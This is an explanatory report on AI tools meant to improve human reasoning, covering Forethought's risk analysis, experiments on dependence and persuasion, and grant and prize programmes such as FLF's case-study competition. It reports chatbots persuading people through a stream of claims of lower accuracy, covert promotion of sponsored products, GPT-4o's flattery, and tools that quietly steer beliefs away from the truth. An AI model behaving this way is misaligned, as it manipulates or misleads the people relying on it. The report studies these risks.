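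A reliability tracker can rate people without their consent, including those who gain from obscurity. Forethought expected those people to attack the ratings, perhaps launch rival tools, and sue. It suggested publishing the method and presenting each score as merely what the method produced. That might help in court, but it wouldn't stop a political party from giving its supporters a rival tracker that rated its own leaders highly.

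Even readers who would benefit may never see the tools. When Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut announced the designs online in *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026), one commenter objected that browser extensions almost never become popular. He said that even ad blockers, which appeal to nearly everyone, had reached only about 30% of internet users after 30 years, and that people had already built several programs for annotating the whole web. Another commenter was building a version anyway and considered starting with the 20 most popular posts on the technology forum Hacker News, where readers might see each other's notes. A third suggested putting the tools inside AI assistants that people already use. The first commenter doubted that an assistant could withstand constant exposure to web pages written to manipulate it.

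Forethought had suggested working through existing platforms, or through experts who pass the benefit on, as forecasters do with data from weather satellites. The route through platforms is partly open. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) reports that major platforms are adopting notes modelled on X's as an alternative to top-down fact-checking. But those notes let a platform leave the judgement to volunteers, and its owners would be much less comfortable with a score beside every politician's name. The route through experts needs money, and a reader of Forethought's designs asked who would pay the few people whose careful checking everyone else relied on.

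### When AI can write the tools

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April, Forethought asked what would happen to this work once AI systems did most research and software development. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong version of a tool quickly, so a small team's skill at building would matter less. Computing power, adoption and ground truth would become scarce instead. Adoption matters because an excellent tool is useless if the wrong people use it or nobody does. Ground truth matters because an AI system can't improve a tool very far without some way of telling a better answer from a worse one.

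Early tools need little ground truth because general models already have fairly good judgement. The lack of ground truth matters more when developers try to make a tool excellent. People could supply the missing judgement by marking answers, but marking will take up a larger share of the cost as the rest of the work is automated. Suppose a project spends $9 million on development and $1 million on human marking. If automation cuts development to $1 million, marking goes from a tenth of the budget to half, and there will be pressure to cut it.

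One of the two main dangers Forethought saw was epistemic misalignment, its term for a tool that steers beliefs away from the truth without anyone noticing. Suppose a company trains a policy adviser on experts' ratings, and the experts are good at spotting false statements but bad at noticing what an answer leaves out. Training removes the false statements but not the omissions, and because the ratings rise every month, everybody thinks the tool is improving. In Forethought's most extreme example, people hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are, because their tools misled them about consciousness.

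A second AI system could check the first, but it may have subtle faults of its own. If each generation of checkers halves the errors it inherits, a 10% error rate falls to 5% and then 2.5%, but if each increases them by 50%, the rate rises to 15% and then 22.5%. Without some independent check, people couldn't tell which was happening.

Trust lock-in, or lasting but undeserved reliance on a tool, can begin in two ways. Someone with an agenda may build a tool that only appears neutral. Or an early, mediocre tool may become popular before better ones exist, which Forethought considered more likely. People would trust it because others used it, and it would recommend itself when they asked for advice. The two dangers make each other worse, because people are less likely to discover a tool's hidden faults if they have stopped consulting anything else.

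Forethought compared three uses of AI to show that the dangers vary:

| Use | Can people check the answers? | Main worry | Useful now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, once the event happens | None that is pressing | Models trained only on text from before a fixed date |
| Tracking misinformation | Often, but it takes judgement | Trust lock-in | Early tools that outsiders can audit |
| Conceptual research, such as philosophy | Hardly ever | Epistemic misalignment | Research on training methods that lead towards truth |

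Forecasting is the safest of the three, though Forethought noted two exceptions. Very long-range forecasts have the same problem as philosophy, because nobody can check them in time. And a forecaster that everyone trusted could change what it was forecasting. If it gave a bank a 60% chance of failing, depositors might withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Forethought thought AI forecasters would have to be very widely trusted before this became a serious problem.

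Automation may make misinformation harder to fight. A good fact-checking service currently needs experienced editors, and Forethought believed responsible organisations had more of them than propagandists did. If computing power replaces editors, propagandists can buy as much of it as anyone else. Forethought therefore wanted trustworthy tools to become popular soon.

In conceptual research, Forethought worried that people would adopt answers too easily. A satisfying answer about the nature of consciousness could spread widely before anybody knew how to test it. Forethought suggested looking for "self-play" methods, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other, as game-playing programs do. The rules of a game determine who won, but anyone using self-play in philosophy would first need a reason to think that the winning argument was usually the true one.

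Forethought's remedies are weakest for the danger it describes in the gravest terms. In the online comments on its article, one reader argued that the only way to be justifiably confident about this problem was to solve metaphilosophy, meaning to work out what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. A co-author replied that they were aiming instead for a set of measures that would each help a little and might, with some luck, be enough. The reader worried that AI executives would read such an article and conclude that the problem was under control, and asked how large the remaining risk was. The co-author gave no figure, but said that even solving metaphilosophy would not be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well, and that slower AI development would probably help.

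### Does relying on AI weaken people's own reasoning?

Forethought briefly mentioned that people who rely on these tools might gradually lose their ability to think critically. The best direct evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The second experiment had a similar design. The third tested reading comprehension, and people who had used AI also did worse after losing access to it. The table gives the results for fractions.

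| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed many weak participants who were working alone, but few of those who could get answers from the AI. In the second experiment they based exclusions on a test given before the practice, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but the difference in the second (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance.

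How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Liu and colleagues caution that participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although both had done about equally well on the first test.

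A trial in schools supports the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a study by Bastani and colleagues, who randomly gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without GPT-4. Liu and colleagues report that a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. The effect may also last. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* describes a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied traditionally.

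These experiments show that people learn less when a machine does their practice for them, not that they become worse at thinking in general. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) recommend distinguishing particular skills from basic cognitive abilities. An official who stops making her own forecasts may get worse at forecasting without becoming less intelligent, but she would need that skill to notice that her software had gone wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment closer to how people use a fact-checker. Participants became less willing to admit ignorance after getting AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had money at stake.

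The Future of Life Foundation says tools should inform people's decisions without taking them over. According to Video Highlight's summary of the January podcast, Sourbut supports software that asks users clarifying questions and leaves the decision to them. The conversation also covered junior professionals, who may miss out on training if senior colleagues delegate work to AI, and programmers, who lost little when they stopped writing machine code long ago. The comparison with programmers is only partly reassuring, because a minister can't run a policy to see whether it works, as a programmer can with a program.

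The results for tutoring software and for people who asked for hints suggest that good design can help. But most of Liu's participants asked for answers when they had the choice, and a busy official is likely to do the same. A tool that always asked her questions before answering would protect her skills better, but she might switch to a competitor that answered right away.

### How far chatbots shift beliefs

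DeliberationBench tested whether chatbots move opinions in the same direction as informed discussion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far chatbots can move opinions when used to persuade. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the model's position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

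A model instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 percentage points, and one instructed to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

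Chatbots persuade mostly by supplying apparent facts quickly, which a rhetoric-highlighting tool that underlines emotional language would miss. Checking those facts would be more useful, but the reader would need the results before the conversation ended.

Persuasion also needs little computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a far larger version of GPT-4o. Someone with an agenda could therefore build a persuasive adviser long before automated research made it easy to build a truthful one.

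The effects fade slowly. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. Immediately after a conversation, AI had moved attitudes by 12.9 points and expert human persuaders by 7.3. After 5 to 10 months, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, and the human effect had shrunk to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks. A single conversation evidently has little effect after most of a year, but these studies didn't test what happens when someone consults the same adviser every day, which is the situation Forethought fears.

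Warnings may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when researchers had instructed a chatbot to promote it. Warning shoppers in advance and labelling the products "Sponsored" lowered this only to 55.5%. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent lowered it more, to 40.7%. The small effect of the warnings may not carry over from shopping to politics, but it is discouraging for reliability tracking, which relies on "health warnings" to make people discount what unreliable speakers say.

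### What is left for people with little computing power

If developers and governments will eventually build the strongest tools, a small team has to find work that those tools will still need. One option is public evaluation, Forethought's compromise for such teams, which can be cheap. In a flip test with 400 pairs of questions, the answers would cost $16 in total at two cents each. An unbiased model would usually be harsher on its maker's rival in about 45% to 55% of the pairs, so 56% would be more than chance usually produces. Testing for dependence costs more because it needs people, but Liu's method would work for a forecasting aid. Officials could use the aid for a month and then make some forecasts without it, alongside colleagues who never had it.

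Auditing goes further than testing a tool's answers, because it examines how the tool reached them. Forethought wanted people to be able to do this so that they could settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Outsiders can test answers without anyone's permission, but an audit requires the tool's owner to keep records and share them. A funder could make that a condition of a grant, while a volunteer has no power to demand it of OpenAI.

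Collecting data is a good use of time now because much of the work depends on human schedules, which more computing power can't speed up. For example, a record of a ministry's arguments and their results over five years takes five years to collect. Forethought suggested gathering people's judgements about which decisions were wise, and recording researchers' internal discussions so that AI systems could later learn how good research happens.

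Early adoption is the most awkward of the four, because getting people to use an imperfect tool is also how trust lock-in begins. Forethought replied that some tool will always come first, and that it would be a pity if only the people who worry about lock-in held back. This is a fair argument for building a tool early, but good intentions don't stop it from becoming the mediocre incumbent. Its builders could reduce the risk by publishing its errors and letting users take their data to a rival. Those promises are easier to make before the tool has users to lose.

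## 2025 to 2026: small grants, a hackathon and a $200,000 competition

A small team with an idea for a reasoning tool could also look for money outside the fellowship and Coefficient Giving's call. Manifund, a website for charitable grants, and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, held a hackathon, a contest to build something in a day. The Cosmos Institute made small grants with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, made larger grants. FLF held a competition with cash prizes.

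| Programme | Award | Time to build | Selection | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund and Elicit hackathon | Three winners shared $10,000 | 8 hours | Judges watched demos | Nine projects |
| Cosmos and FIRE grants | Usually $1,000–$10,000 | 90 days | Written applications | Prototypes and at least one large study |
| Foresight Institute, 2026 call | Usually $30,000–$100,000 | Up to several years | Applications, with technical advisers | Decisions due around January 2027 |
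| FLF competition | $5,000–$50,000 | About six weeks | Judges tried finished entries | More than $200,000 in prizes |

Because a grant pays people before they build, the funder loses the money if nothing comes of the work. A prize shifts that risk to the entrants by paying only after they build. Funders can then see many attempts for little money, but prizes favour people who can afford to work unpaid or who already have something to enter.

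### Eight hours to build a tool

About 40 people came to the hackathon in early 2025, according to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit had been considering a grants programme or a fellowship, but Austin Chen of Manifund persuaded him to start with something smaller. Chen liked that builders could try risky ideas without worrying about users or revenue, and that they had to show something by the end of the day.

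Panda Smith and Charlie George won a share of the prize for a program that looks for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. A language model examines the paper's reasoning without any outside clues about the paper's reliability. Smith and George ran the program on 100 papers, and Chen praised them for not relying on one or two successful examples. But 100 papers is still a small test. If 2% of papers contain such an error, the sample would include about two of them, too few to show what share the program catches. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of the sound papers, that would be about five false alarms. Smith was surprised by how much bad research there seemed to be, which could mean that science is in poor shape or that many of the flags were wrong.

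Another winner, David Nachman's Squaretable, helps with personal decisions. A language model suggests options, the factors that matter, a weight for each factor and a mark for each option. Ordinary arithmetic then multiplies the marks by the weights and adds them up. Someone choosing between two flats might see this:

| | Rent (weight 5) | Commute (weight 3) | Light (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
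| Flat A | 8 | 4 | 5 | 62 |
| Flat B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 64 |

Flat B comes out narrowly ahead. If she raises the weight on rent to 6 and lowers the weight on the commute to 2, flat A scores higher, by 66 to 60. The table is useful mainly because it shows her that the choice depends on how much she minds commuting. The model's marks could still be wrong, and Nachman himself didn't seem impressed by them. Stuhlmüller suggested adding one column at a time so that users could check the marks as they appeared.

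The third winner, Campbell Hutcheson's Symphronesis, highlights the passages in a LessWrong post that commenters dispute. Someone at the event thought it was a pity to build this for the website that already had the most support for such tools.

Ben Rachbach and William Saunders wrote a program to screen all the proposals on Manifund for those worth a closer look. It didn't win, but Stuhlmüller said he needed it. Chen, who had tried to build something similar, wasn't impressed by its scores but considered offering a bounty for a better version.

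Manifund acknowledged several weaknesses in the event. The organisers had hoped for 15 to 20 projects and more newcomers from outside their networks, but Elicit's teams won two of the three prizes. Judging projects by their demos favoured good presenters, and the organisers saw no clear plan for how the projects would stay in use. Stuhlmüller had asked in his opening speech how anyone could tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is merely a fun interface, and a day of demos could not answer that.

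### Ninety days and up to $10,000

Cosmos and FIRE offered $1 million in cash and computing credits for tools that challenge people's thinking and support open debate, according to the listing *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking*. In late 2025, Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduced a second group, made up of 24 people with 20 projects, chosen from hundreds of applications. Some of them came from Cosmos's general programme. At $10,000 each, 20 grants cost $200,000, so the $1 million probably had to cover several rounds and a good deal of computing.

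Zaria Jalan of the MIT Media Lab proposed Hydrangea, which would label social media posts whose claims differ from their sources. If a post says that coffee prevents dementia but links to a study that found only that coffee drinkers had less dementia, the label would point out the difference. The task is manageable in 90 days because the program doesn't have to decide whether coffee helps. Ben Harris planned Bridge, a search engine for evidence and counter-claims.

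Steve Rathje, a psychologist about to join Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to build a chatbot that people enjoy even though it doesn't flatter them. If he succeeds, developers will have less reason to sacrifice honesty for popularity, as happened with GPT-4o. A fair test would have to last weeks, since people may enjoy an argumentative chatbot for an afternoon and then go back to one that agrees with them.

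DeliberationBench, which tested chatbots' influence on political opinions, was also in this group, and its team got well past a prototype. Paying each of its 4,088 participants $2.50 would have used up a $10,000 grant, and FLF also contributed. A small grant can evidently help with serious research, but other funders may have to pay for most of it.

Cosmos Institute reported that the first group of grantees had built early prototypes of writing tools that keep the writer's voice and of interfaces that give people finer control over AI systems.

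### The Foresight Institute's larger grants

The Foresight Institute awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total, according to its *Automating Research and Forecasting* call. Much of that call was for AI systems that would automate science by reading papers, forming hypotheses and running experiments. A few of Foresight's earlier grants more directly helped people reason. One paid for an open-source assistant for forecasters, and another for a test of whether debate between different AI assistants makes their forecasts more accurate.

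A third used language models to estimate how likely scientific findings are to replicate. Testers can score these estimates like any other forecast. The call also asked for past-casting tools, which Finnveden had recommended in 2024, and for records that would let an institution trace each forecast to its sources.

Foresight names Benjamin Wilson as a grantee. He later reported Metaculus's summer 2026 results. Such a grant may help partly by keeping a capable person in the field, whatever happens to the program it paid for.

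In 2026 Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* asked for tools that use AI to improve group deliberation, decisions and cooperation. Foresight also wanted evidence on when human control over AI improves results and when it is only for show. Grantees must publish their code, data and outputs, so another team could take over a tool when the money runs out. Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will spend time at its shared workspaces, which may exclude builders who can't travel. Applications closed on 31 October, and the review takes about three months.

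### FLF's three cases

FLF opened its Epistemic Case Study Competition on 4 June 2026, with entries due on 19 July. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) explained that AI research tools mostly produce something for one person's use. A student who asks a chatbot about nuclear waste gets a report, and the next student has to start over. FLF wanted methods for making knowledge bases that other people could check, correct and extend. It set aside about $200,000 for prizes and offered early feedback to anyone who sent in a plan by 21 June.

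Entrants had to show their methods on difficult cases, the first of which was the origin of COVID-19. The evidence is plentiful and public, but a newcomer would struggle to make sense of it. In early 2024 Saar Wilf debated Peter Miller on the question for $100,000. Wilf, who founded Rootclaim, a project that puts probabilities on disputed questions, argued that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Miller argued that it spread from animals. After more than 15 hours of debate, both judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, decided in Miller's favor.

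The second case was whether the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists agree that it won't, so the challenge is to show why they are confident. They expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once. In case that theory is wrong, they add that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have hit the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also point to the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. A good tool would show a reader who doubts the evaporation theory that the case for the collider's safety then depends on the evidence from those stars.

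The third case was whether eggs are healthy. The question is vague because the answer may depend on who eats them, how many, and what they would eat instead. Sourbut and Jacobson thought many everyday questions are like this, and that much of the work in answering them is deciding what to ask.

A method can do well on one of these cases and badly on another. Software that searches for disagreement would suit the COVID-19 debate, but on black holes it might give a fringe theorist as much space as the physicists. The judges would also try entries on other subjects, so tailoring a tool to these three would not help much.

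The first criterion in FLF's *Judging Criteria* was whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about a case. The others were whether it works on other subjects, produces output people can build on, improves with better models, has a clear method, resists manipulation, and offers new insight. Judges were to test entries more fairly than the hackathon's demos did, by comparing each one with what an ordinary AI research tool finds on the same question and by trying it on something they were curious about themselves.

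### One claim about eggs

FLF uses the term "epistemic stack" for software in three layers: ingestion, structure and assessment. An invented newspaper claim, that eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease by 10%, shows what each layer would do.

Ingestion collects the claim and records where it came from. The software finds the study behind the article and notes who ran it, when, and that participants described their diet once, in a questionnaire. It also finds two websites that make the same claim in different words and links both to that study.

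At the structure layer, the software maps how claims bear on one another. The study supports the claim that people who eat an egg a day have more heart disease. Concluding that eggs cause heart disease requires assuming that these people are otherwise similar to everyone else. The software attaches objections to that assumption, such as evidence that the egg eaters smoke more. It also separates claims that look alike, since a finding about people with diabetes may not apply to others.

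Assessment is where someone decides what to believe. The newspaper and the two websites count as one piece of evidence. If 30% of the egg-eaters smoke and 20% of the others do, and smoking doubles the risk, the egg-eaters would have about 8% more heart disease even if eggs were harmless (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08). So the reader most needs to know whether the researchers allowed for smoking. The software might also show that a 10% increase would raise a 10% chance of heart disease over the next decade to only 11%.

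Keeping the layers separate lets people who disagree share most of the work. A cautious reader and a relaxed one can use the same records and the same map, then reach different conclusions about breakfast. If the researchers withdraw the study, one correction reaches both readers. But mistakes spread just as easily. If an AI system misreads the study, it will mislead everyone who relies on its record.

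### Twenty-three orders of magnitude

Six Bayesian analyses of the same COVID-19 evidence gave answers that, according to Sourbut and Jacobson, spanned 23 orders of magnitude. The highest odds were therefore about 10²³ times the lowest. A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds of a laboratory leak before looking at the evidence, and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ …

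Each ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the virus leaked, divided by the chance of seeing it if the virus came from animals. Because the ratios are multiplied together, modest disagreements soon become enormous. If one analyst thinks each of 20 pieces of evidence favours a leak by nearly 4 to 1, and another thinks each favours animals by the same amount, their ratios differ by a factor of 14 on each piece, and their final odds differ by a factor of 14²⁰, or about 10²³. Starting odds can explain much less of the gap, since even a thousandfold difference in them would account for only three of the 23 orders of magnitude.

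Intelligent people can easily disagree by a factor of 14. For example, the virus has a furin cleavage site, a short feature that helps it enter human cells. Its closest known relatives lack one, but some more distant coronaviruses have one. There is no formula for choosing which viruses to compare it with. Given the same facts, an analyst who looks at its close relatives will find the site surprising in nature, while one who looks at coronaviruses in general won't.

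Analysts can also count one piece of evidence several times. Early known patients lived near a market that sold live animals, many had visited it, and swabs from its stalls tested positive. If each of these observations favoured an animal origin by 100 to 1, multiplying them would give a million to one. But officials may have looked for the virus mainly around the market, in which case they could have made all three observations whatever its origin. If there is a 5% chance that this happened, the three together can favour an animal origin by at most 20 to 1. Ignoring that possibility overstates the evidence by a factor of at least 50,000. A range of six results also depends only on the highest and lowest, so one overconfident analysis can account for most of it.

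A shared knowledge base could help with some of this. It could record that the market observations depend on how officials searched, and warn anyone who multiplied them together. It could also show where the analysts disagree, perhaps that five of the 23 orders of magnitude come from the market and three from the genome, so people would know what to argue about. Rootclaim complained that the live debate favoured whoever had memorised more, and any such advantage would shrink if both sides could look everything up.

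A knowledge base can't supply patient records that investigators never collected or released, or settle which comparison is right for the furin site. It could even create false agreement. If all six analysts accepted the same AI system's suggested ratios, the gap between their estimates might shrink from 23 orders of magnitude to two without anyone getting closer to the truth.

### The prizes

On 1 October FLF announced awards of more than $200,000 and said it was "still investing in this space". The rules had set three prize levels: $5,000 to $15,000 for a mild improvement on existing methods, up to $35,000 for a notable one, and up to $50,000 for work that changed how FLF thought about the problem. FLF expected to pay some entrants to continue their work, on terms agreed with each, and estimated a 75% chance of making such an offer to anyone who won $50,000.

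Bruce Lewis won $5,000 for HowTruthful, as he recounts in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (2026). HowTruthful shows a statement with a truth rating from 1 to 5 and a list of points for and against it. Each point links to its own page, with its own rating and arguments, so readers can keep going until they reach something they can judge.

Lewis had been developing HowTruthful before the contest and had rejected every idea for adding AI, because he wanted people to decide for themselves what was true. He changed his mind when he saw from FLF's layers that AI could do the tedious work of ingestion and structure and leave assessment to people. For the contest, he wrote instructions that let an AI agent turn a document or a YouTube video into a set of linked statements. Each statement from a video includes a link to the moment when the speaker made it. The agent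 also has to make every statement understandable by itself, so "it looks blue" becomes "the sky looks blue".

Some judges found HowTruthful's interface charming and others did not. The judges also wanted "a bit more meat on the backend" so that many people could use the tool together. Lewis has since let users publish a whole tree of arguments with one click, and build on somebody else's tree. About 200 people joined the contest's online forum, and Lewis says some have stayed and are still improving their work.

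### What a few thousand dollars can buy

Lewis's prize seems to have made a difference, though not mainly by paying for his time. He already had the tool. The contest gave him a better idea of where AI belonged in it, people to discuss it with, and encouragement to continue. FLF could have given him much of that for less than $5,000, but fewer people would have taken part without prizes.

Contests also get a lot of work for the money. If 100 people had each spent two weeks on an entry, $200,000 would have paid for 8,000 hours at $25 an hour, and most of those people would have received nothing. Some good candidates can't work on those terms. One reader who replied to FLF's announcement on LessWrong had been thinking of taking time off work to build something like this, but said 19 July was too soon. Cosmos's grants suit such a person better because recipients get the money first and have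 90 days to use it.

Maintaining a tool costs far more than building a prototype, because websites change their layout, AI companies withdraw old models, and users report faults. At the salary Sentinel budgeted for an engineer, one day of upkeep a week would cost $24,000 a year, more than twice the usual maximum grant from Cosmos and FIRE. HowTruthful charges $10 a year for its premium version, so it would need 500 subscribers to earn the $5,000 that Lewis won.

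Small sums don't bring users, though FLF offered to be one. Sourbut and Jacobson wrote that FLF hoped to use the tools in its own planning, where good work could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. That would give the tools a more definite first user than most prototypes have, though FLF would probably judge them leniently.

Testing whether a tool helps people costs less than either, and funders could pay for it separately. A tester could randomly give people either the new tool or an ordinary AI research assistant, have them investigate a topic, and then ask them questions about it. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers would take about 400 people in each group. At $10 per person, that is $8,000, so FLF's prize money would have covered 25 such trials. The egg case could supply suitable questions, such as whether a particular study adjusted for smoking,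 even though nobody has a final answer about eggs.
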